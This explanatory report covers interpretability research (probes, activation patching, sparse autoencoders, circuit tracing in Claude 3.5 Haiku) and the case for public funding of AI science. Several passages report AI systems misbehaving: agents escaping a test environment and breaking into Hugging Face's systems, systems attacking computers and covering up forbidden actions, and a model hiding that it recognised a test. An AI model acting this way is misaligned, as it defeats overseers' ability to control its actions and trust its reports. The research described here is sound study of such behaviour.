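Researchers are much worse at forecasting a model's behaviour. They can say roughly what makes memorisation more likely, but not which passages a model will memorise. They know that training data and models are both biased, but they lack studies that quantify the link between the two through every stage of a language model's training. Each stage could amplify, preserve or weaken a bias. Hall and colleagues found that classifiers in controlled settings amplify bias mainly when they can recognise a person's group more easily than the thing they are supposed to classify. Nobody has shown that this applies to chatbots. Developers also cannot forecast which cultures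 a model will misrepresent, or whether it will still refuse the same requests after the next round of fine-tuning.

More and better curves may close part of this gap. Simon and colleagues doubt that mathematics can close all of it, because a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, to forecast whether a training run will produce a deceptive model, researchers first need to know what deception looks like inside a network. Simon and colleagues expect that knowledge to come from interpretability.

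## The case for studying the finished model from the inside

Interpretability researchers usually begin with a model that already exists. Biecek and colleagues, who argued for a discipline of Model Science in June 2026, justify starting there by the number of people who already use such models. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users when they wrote, and Meta AI had passed a billion monthly users by late 2025. A better theory of training might improve later models, but these people depend on models already released.

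### Deployed models as specimens

On this view, AI research rewards people for building the next model and gives them little reason to understand the current one. Researchers judge progress mainly by record benchmark scores. Once a new model beats the record, they lose interest in the model that held it, even if it is still widely used.

Developers download one version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, 4.1 million times a month. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invents phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of transcripts, and that 38% of these inventions are harmful, for example because they contain violence. These inventions would barely change an average error rate. DeGrave and colleagues showed that models that scored very well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays often relied on marks of a particular hospital, such as visible medical devices. The X-ray case is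 the better argument for looking inside a model, because anyone can catch an invented sentence by comparing the transcript with the recording.

Biecek and colleagues divide the study of models into four kinds of work. Separate groups of researchers now do this work and publish it in different places.

| Work | Question | Example | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Does the model work reliably where people use it? | Testers search for inputs that make the model fail | Tests rarely cover the larger systems that contain the model |
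| Explore | Which computations produce its behaviour? | Researchers trace a circuit in GPT-2 | Nobody has the true answer to compare an explanation with |
| Steer | How can people change its behaviour without retraining? | Developers erase knowledge about bioweapons | Many methods work without anyone knowing why |
| Refine | How does further training change it? | Fine-tuning on insecure code made a model give malicious advice on unrelated subjects | Nobody can say in advance which behaviours will appear or vanish |

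The last row overlaps with the study of training. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, listed interfaces for human users in its place, so the discipline's scope is still changing. The central idea is still that a model scientist would keep one model fixed and vary the data, whereas data scientists usually keep one dataset fixed and try many models on it.

Biecek and colleagues want three shared collections to help researchers build on each other's findings, including a catalogue of datasets and a catalogue of models. The datasets are needed because a serious analysis of a single model can require dozens of them and thousands of test cases. The model catalogue would record which models descend from which. Developers have built over 180,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and if researchers found a bias in a parent model, they could use the catalogue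 to find which derivatives to check.

The remaining collection is a store of findings, perhaps in the style of Wikipedia. Each entry would record one finding about one version of a model and link to the material needed to reproduce it. Such findings are now scattered across papers, blog posts and companies' internal documents. The precedent is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that has become a standard in computer security. A non-profit consortium would run the store independently of any AI company, check contributions and manage the disclosure of dangerous vulnerabilities.

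Biecek and colleagues draw on neuroscience to argue for spending years on a single model. Brenda Milner studied one patient, H.M., for over fifty years after surgery left him unable to form lasting new memories. Her work revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory. Caramazza argued in 1986 that a single patient can teach researchers more than a group, because the group's members have different injuries and averaging blurs the effect of each. An average score across many models could hide a mechanism in the same way. AI researchers also have an advantage over neurologists because they can damage a model, restore it and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

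The analogy has a weak point. What Milner learned from H.M. applied to other people because human brains share an anatomy, but we can't assume that two AI models share an internal structure. Biecek and colleagues partly allow for this by treating single cases as a source of hypotheses and calling for studies of many models to test how general they are.

The researchers expect critics to object that all the pieces already exist, since verification, interpretability and auditing each have their own conferences. They concede that this is partly correct, but reply that people in these fields don't know each other's work. In their experience, someone who studies the insides of vision models often doesn't know who is doing the closest work on language models, and an auditor who finds a fault rarely comes across the interpretability research that might explain it. Only a few researchers report this,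 but it is plausible because these communities publish separately.

Critics may also say that specialisation is healthy and that merging the fields too early would dilute their expertise. Biecek and colleagues agree that merging too early can do harm. They ask for a common vocabulary, shared standards and places to meet, and point out that the Society for Neuroscience did not abolish neuroanatomy or neuropsychology. Some of their requests would make sense even if the fields stayed apart, such as asking conferences to accept an in-depth analysis of one model as a contribution in its own right, and asking funders to support the catalogues for many years.

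Biderman and colleagues instead complain that companies' production needs and anxiety about advanced AI have pushed interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. Such explanations help companies with compliance, but their scientific value depends first on whether they are true, which researchers can check in several ways.

### Probing

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

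Asking the model does not settle such questions. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But inside the model, one path had estimated the sum at roughly 92 while another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95.

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Attention moves information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons process the information at each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. To find out whether they contain the fact that Dallas is in Texas, a researcher runs the model on sentences about many cities, records the activations $x$ at one layer, and fits

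$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for Texan cities and close to 0 for the rest. If $w \cdot x + b$ is 3 for a city, the probe gives a 95% probability that the city is in Texas. The researcher then tests the probe on cities that were not in its examples.

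If the probe succeeds on these, the activations contain information about the state, but the model may not use it. A flexible probe can also learn to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations, so researchers train a second probe on arbitrary labels and distrust the result if it does nearly as well. To show that the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

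### Activation patching

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which leads to "Sacramento", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Dallas prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards Sacramento, that place in the network carries information that the answer depends on.

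A common measure is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", written $m$:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 in the Dallas run, −4 in the Oakland run and −2 after patching. The patch moved the score by 6 out of a possible 8, so the effect is 75%. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the relevant information is. In a cruder version, researchers switch a component off.

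A large effect doesn't show what the information is. The patched activations might stand for the city, the state or the capital itself. A researcher who thinks they stand for the state can test this by patching in activations from a prompt about Houston. Since Houston is also in Texas, the answer should stay the same, and if it changes, the explanation is wrong. Small effects are harder to interpret. A second component may carry the same information, so removing either one alone makes no difference. Patching can also put the network in a mixed state that never arises in ordinary use, where its behaviour may be unrepresentative.

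### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and patching require researchers to guess in advance which concept to look for. They can't easily avoid this by examining neurons one at a time, because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

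A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that first converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_i$, none of them negative, and then rebuilds $x$ from those strengths. Every feature has a direction $d_i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

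The squared term is the error in the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. The other term penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, so training favours descriptions that need few features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that $x$ is only two numbers long, $(3, 4)$, and that the autoencoder has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two features together rebuild $x$ exactly, with strengths 3 and 4. The third can do it alone, with strength 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7, for the two features and 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Lowering its strength to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.495, which brings the total down to 0.4975. If the researcher sets $\lambda$ to 10, the total is lowest when no features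 are used at all. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

To interpret a feature, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most and write a label, such as "Texas". To confirm the label, they also need to check that the feature responds to Texas in new text, stays inactive elsewhere, and pushes the model's output towards Texas when they increase its activation. The rebuilt activations must also work as a substitute for the originals, which researchers can test by putting them back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Readable labels alone are weak evidence, since autoencoders trained from different seeds can find different features, and even networks with random weights can yield some that look meaningful.

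### Circuit tracing

Features describe what is in the activations, but a circuit also has to show how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed doing this with transcoders. A transcoder imitates what a block of neurons does to its input, using a wider layer of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended the idea across layers in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), so that each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. They also trained their transcoder to keep errors small and few features active. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

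To trace a circuit, the researchers run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. They hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning which tokens the model draws information from, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons. With these corrections, called error nodes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Fixing the attention pattern also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

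$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of strength 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. The sum of these contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only those that matter most for the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features, and those that remain explain about 20% less of the model's behaviour than the full set. The researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and draw a diagram.

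For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model output other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model output "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

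Such tests are necessary because the substitute can match the model's output and still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on a later one in their diagrams with the real effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the substitute and the model in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

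*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, cross-layer transcoders could misrepresent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual penalty on active features encourages this, because representing fewer steps takes fewer features. The Dallas diagram includes direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. The researchers interpret these connections as a shortcut inside the model, but they could instead be an artefact of this kind. The Texas step is better supported, because the bias makes such steps harder to find and the California swap confirmed it.

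Researchers also measure how much of a diagram passes through features rather than the unreadable error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important step, while the replacement score counts only paths that run through features all the way from input to output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compared designs on 100 prompts. Letting the layers share one budget of 360 active features per token, instead of giving each layer its own, raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. These gains are small, and neither score measures whether the features have been labelled correctly.

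Researchers also face a trade-off between how easily people can read a circuit and how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in an earlier study had a faithfulness of 0.21. This means, roughly, that the circuits kept about a fifth of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside them with average values.

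Fixing the attention pattern also limits what the method can explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", the kind of completion that induction heads produce. Their diagram shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, not why the model attended to that word, so the method leaves the central step of the field's best-known circuit unexplained.

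### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

The poetry experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows what the method can do when it works. They gave the model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A system that predicts one word at a time could write this without planning, by starting with anything plausible and choosing a rhyme at the end, and the researchers expected to find that Haiku did this.

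Researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the model and found that an important part of the circuit was already active at the line break, before the second line began. At that point, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the second line, as a step towards a comparison with a rabbit.

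When the researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Making the change at other tokens had no effect. They also activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning point in 25 random poems. The model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, usually after rewriting the rest of the line to suit it.

Hanna and Ameisen later studied rhyme planning using two conditions, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarises. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must cause the model to write it. These conditions make "planning" testable, and the rabbit poem meets both. It is less clear how often Haiku plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed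 some features or the model does not always plan.

The method fails more often than it succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough judgement made without a formal criterion. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. In one failed case, the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because error nodes covered almost all of the disguised text. The method is also slow. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, it took a few hours of human effort to understand a circuit for a prompt of only tens of words.

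### Frontier models by late 2026

Other groups have since rebuilt circuit tracing for open-weight models. A review on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features, lists a free software library for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On its own largest models, Anthropic has increasingly used methods that read the activations more directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to turn activations into a written description, and another learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised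 that it was being tested but did not say so in its output.

Fluent English is easy to believe, but this training does not explicitly reward truth, so a description could help rebuild the activations and still mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and anyone else who uses the technique will need to do the same.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, followed in July. To build it, researchers calculate how small changes in the activations at one layer would affect what the model later produces, then average the result over many positions in text. The average is a fixed table of numbers that converts the activations at that layer into words. Anthropic calls a subset of the model's internal patterns the "J-space" and compares it to a well-known theory of conscious thought. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future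 of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that the company had only drawn an analogy, though many readers thought it was claiming that its models are conscious.

Averaging over so many positions adds noise. In *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved lens that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a table to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In the Dallas example, that step would be "Texas".

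By the end of 2026, researchers could often read concepts inside a frontier model that did not appear in its output, and Anthropic was doing so in audits. Nobody had come close to a complete account of how such a model works, and the researchers who had hoped for one were changing their plans.

### Full explanations or useful interventions

The ambitious camp wants to work out what each component of a model does and how the components work together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says developers now discover ways around a model's safeguards by trial and error. If they could see inside the model, he says, they might be able to block all such workarounds systematically and list the dangerous information it contains.

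Lindsey and colleagues argue that probing works well once a researcher has a hypothesis, but that more capable models may use mechanisms nobody would guess. They compare circuit tracing to a microscope because it lets researchers notice things they were not looking for. For example, they expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but circuit tracing revealed that it planned them in advance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, announced on 1 December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). During that year, the team had also got disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge progress by results on a proxy task, which can be measured today and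 stands in for the eventual goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Curiosity-driven work may continue, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether it has been useful.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published the same day, Nanda (2025) supported this with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied how a Claude Sonnet model behaved when it recognised a test. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda, who helped found the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. He sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

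A commenter on the DeepMind statement objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would change, least of all before they had the theories. This is a fair argument against choosing only projects with a visible payoff, but it is less useful for deciding which curiosity-driven projects to support, since anyone can make the same argument for work that leads nowhere.

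The two camps also accept different evidence. A proxy task can show that an intervention works, but the researcher may still not know why, just as doctors prescribed aspirin long before they knew how it worked. A traced circuit gives part of the explanation, though so far only for some prompts and after hours of work.

Anthropic has since moved closer to DeepMind's position. On 3 December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had long been to understand models fully, but that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text may miss problems. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and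 tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do so.

The team still lists the basic science of how models think and generalise among its directions. But if interpretability teams at both companies now choose much of their work based on what will help soon, slower research into how models work may need other funding.

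## The case for dedicated funding

Proponents of a science of AI want governments and philanthropists to pay for research that companies neglect, out of budgets reserved for it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Basic knowledge about how models work is a public good, so companies supply too little of it.
2. Companies choose questions that serve their products, and they control what their own researchers and outside evaluators publish.
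3. Researchers outside the companies lack computing power and cannot look inside frontier models.
4. General AI budgets drift towards building AI systems or applying them in other fields.

All four are empirical claims, apart from the definition of a public good. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that explaining AI models deserves the money more than whatever it would otherwise have funded.

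### Why companies might supply too little

A public good benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose a finding about training would cost $10 million to produce and would save each of ten companies $3 million. Together they would gain $30 million, but no single company would spend $10 million to save $3 million. If a finding costs $c$ and is worth $b$ to each of $n$ companies, it is worth producing but no company will pay for it alone when

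$$b < c < nb$$

Users and regulators may benefit too, and their gains don't appear in any company's accounts.

The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences applies this reasoning to safety research in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. It accepts that the leading companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. But it thinks they often have less incentive to do basic research than to improve products, especially when the benefits of the research are spread over many people or lie far in the future. It therefore funds researchers at universities and nonprofits.

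The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that governments should add money to an industry that already spends trillions of dollars because the total matters less than which research it supports. Companies have made huge advances in what models can do, without similar advances in interpretability or security. IFP argues that governments have corrected such imbalances before, for example by funding solar power and the early internet.

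However, companies have sometimes made this knowledge public. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, data and training in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022, which any rival could use to plan its training runs.

Companies can also profit from explanations. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers value an explanation. In mortgage assessment, for instance, the law requires decisions to be explainable. He advised competitors who disliked this plan to invest more in interpretability too.

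So companies have a private reason to fund some of the work, but it is also a reason to keep the results secret. In the example above, a company that kept the finding to itself might gain more than $10 million by getting ahead of its nine rivals. It would then pay for the research, but nobody else would learn the result.

The public-good argument is also in tension with the case advocates make in Washington. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that interpretability is the key to American leadership, as biochemistry was to mastery in medicine. But if the findings are a global public good, Chinese developers will benefit from them too. IFP concedes that this is a problem for open datasets. A government could still decide that the research is worth paying for, but it can't expect to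 keep all the benefits of published work.

### What companies study and publish

There is good evidence that commercial pressure affects what companies study. Current and former staff interviewed for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory increasingly organised around improving and selling its Gemini models. Some researchers felt this was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products.

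DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. Nolan cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it especially hard to publish work that might expose a weakness in a product or reveal a valuable technique. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

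Outside evaluators face restrictions too. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

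Companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, disclosed how often circuit tracing fails. Outsiders can't tell how many other results companies have kept private.

Money alone would not remove these restrictions, because a university group with a large public grant would still have to accept a company's terms to study that company's model. The evidence on publication is therefore a better argument for disclosure rules or conditions on access than for grants.

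### Computing power and access

Researchers outside AI companies may not be able to afford to run a large model, and even if they can, its owner may not let them look inside it.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the score of the largest open-weight model in each on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models had become available. The researchers suggest that engineering and computing costs are part of the reason.

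Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up 810 gigabytes of memory. A university would need at least eleven high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each to load the model, and someone who knew how to split it between them, before it could begin an experiment.

But not all useful research needs a model of this size. Amodei encourages academics to take up interpretability partly because they can study many parts of it without huge computing resources. The computing shortage matters most for work on abilities that only large models have.

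Access is the harder problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders usually get black-box access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the weights and activations. Developers decide who gets deeper access, and have given it to government institutes in the US and UK and, in pilot projects, to the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. Bau and colleagues complained in March 2025 that research on the internals of reasoning models had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI did not let anyone examine the internals of its models. OpenAI has since released open-weight models, but its most capable ones remain closed.

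Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters. They trained small networks to act as auditors, and varied what each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results differed by task:

- **Estimating bias:** The auditors had to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the classifier's internals.
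- **Detecting manipulation:** The auditors had to notice when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Here access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies:** In four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and data and computing gave modest help. With kinds of lie that the auditors had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but more computing did.

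For some audits, a funder can make up for a company's refusal to give access to a model's internals by paying for more queries and computing. This doesn't work for tracing a circuit, because the activations are what the researcher is studying.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The most developed answer to the computing problem is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads. It began in 2024, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, awarded it a $9 million grant (Northeastern University, 2024). NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on a shared cluster, and researchers run experiments on them over the internet.

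Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 405B. On a laptop, the researcher writes a short program with NNsight, NDIF's software library. The program specifies the two prompts, which activations to copy from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, and that the resulting scores of "Austin" and "Sacramento" should be returned. Before running these instructions, NNsight records them as an intervention graph, a diagram of which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them, and where to write the results back.

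The laptop sends this graph to NDIF, which runs the model and carries out the researcher's steps at the right points in the calculation. An experiment cannot use a value to change something that the value itself depends on, because the calculation would then be circular. NDIF returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In the Dallas case these are a few numbers, so the activations never have to leave the cluster.

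Many people can use the same copy of the model because their experiments change the calculation without permanently changing the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used three lines of code to set three neurons in a smaller Llama model to a high value. This reversed the meaning of the model's output, so that it could produce "lie" instead of "truth". In their speed tests, NDIF was faster than loading the model on a university's own cluster for models of three billion weights or more.

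NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. The service solves much of the computing problem for open-weight models, but it doesn't provide the long training runs that Biderman and colleagues want to study. It also can't host Claude or other closed models without their owners' consent.

Bau and colleagues, who include NDIF's director, want companies to adopt the same design for closed models. Outside researchers would send in their code, and the company would run it where the weights are stored, monitor its use and limit how much data could leave, without handing over a copy of the model. The technology is not the main obstacle, since Anthropic built an internal system for remote experiments, called Garçon, several years ago. But companies have reasons to hesitate. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use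 even ordinary black-box access to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of a model.

### How AI budgets drift

A funder that puts all AI research in one budget may end up spending most of it on building or using AI. For example, the July 2025 US plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as the *2025 AI Action Plan*, has an item called "Advance the Science of AI", but the research it proposes is on new ways to make AI more capable.

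In the next item, the administration acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The defence research agency DARPA would lead the programme, with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration also wants these subjects to have priority in the next national research plan, and proposes a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for faults.

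The item does not specify a funding amount. Breaking Defense, a news site, noted that the plan recommends actions but does not require them. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) welcomed the attention to interpretability but said the plan would remain "aspirational" until it had money, staff and deadlines.

Public computing projects can drift in the same way. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory opened a service that gives scientists access to large AI models for analysing data and testing ideas (Collins, 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*). Like NDIF, it runs large models for researchers at public expense, but only NDIF exists so that researchers can examine the models.

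A broad programme can, however, protect research on how AI models work by including a separate call for it. The AI programme at Schmidt Sciences aims both to advance the science of AI and to help AI solve problems in other sciences, but it also runs a separate programme called *AI Interpretability*. The wording of these programmes shows that funding could drift from studying AI to using it in other sciences. Showing that this has happened would require counting the grants.

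### What the proposals ask for

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most detailed account of how the US government could reserve money for interpretability research. Officials would first name interpretability a strategic priority in the national AI research plan, and the White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan. Agencies such as DARPA and NSF would include the work in their budget requests, and Congress would decide how much to give them.

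Other proponents want different things, and several of the requests would not need a research budget at all.

| Proponent | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic grants for universities and nonprofits |
| US AI Action Plan | A DARPA-led programme, priority in the national research plan and a hackathon |
| Amodei | More researchers, more spending by companies, disclosure of safety practices, and export controls on chips |
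| Bau and colleagues | Lasting funds for NDIF and research grants, reserved computing power, and a federal working group on access standards |
| IFP | Prizes, and promises to buy solutions that meet set criteria |
| Federation of American Scientists | Grants, tax credits, research agreements with companies, and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing |

People who argue for public funding often cite Amodei's essay, but he does not ask for public grants in it. He wants the law to make companies disclose how they test models, including how they use interpretability. He thinks export controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to understand their models before building more powerful ones.

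Some groups ask for shared resources. The Center for AI Policy wants the government to make its pilot scheme for research computing permanent, with explainability as a priority. Stephenson and colleagues want a repository of interpretability techniques and standard tests for comparing them. Biecek and colleagues want lasting support for their catalogues. They also point out that medicine has separate career paths for research, diagnosis and teaching, but leave the design of similar careers in AI to future work.

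None of these proposals would give an independent researcher a legal right to look inside a frontier model. Bau and colleagues' proposal comes closest, but its working group would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are generally voluntary. The proposals would thus do more to ease the shortage of computing power than to give researchers access to closed models.

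### Objections to earmarked money

The leading companies already pay for much of the best research, and they have the models. Anthropic, for example, discovered rhyme planning. The Federation of American Scientists cites several companies' papers among the recent breakthroughs that it says justify more public funding. A university might spend a new grant repeating, on an old open-weight model, work that a company has already done on a better one. Grants could also save companies money by paying for research they would have funded themselves, since Amodei expects interpretability to be commercially valuable.

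Proponents such as IFP reply that companies spend plenty but choose different questions than a public programme would. The recent shift at DeepMind and Anthropic towards work with near-term benefits supports this. Outsiders can also check claims that a company has a financial interest in making. These arguments are more convincing for slow research and replication than for developing tools for the newest models, where the companies have a clear advantage. The proposals rely mainly on arguments about incentives and do not estimate how much public money would add to company spending and how much it would replace.

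Dedicated funding also takes money from other sciences. Suppose an agency can fund 100 projects and reserves ten places for the science of AI. If only four of those ten would have won in open competition, the other six displace projects that reviewers rated more highly, perhaps in chemistry or medicine. This loss matters more when budgets are shrinking, and Stephenson and colleagues described deep cuts across the US government in 2025.

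Proponents of the reserved places have to argue that reviewers undervalue this research or overlook its benefits. Amodei mentions "cultural resistance" in universities and reports that a major conference rejected a popular interpretability workshop for doubtful reasons, but this is second-hand evidence about one event. Bau and colleagues argue more convincingly that the research can help other fields. Researchers have extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, and are examining features inside a biology model for new insights into genomes. Philanthropic money avoids part of the problem because it need not come out of a public science budget. If the money is public, evidence can show what the earmark displaces, but someone still has to judge which research matters more.

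Universities may also be too slow. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A student who began a doctorate in 2025 could finish after companies had made the most important decisions. Government money is slow to arrive too, since under the Federation's plan it would come only after a research strategy, a budget memorandum, agency requests and a vote in Congress.

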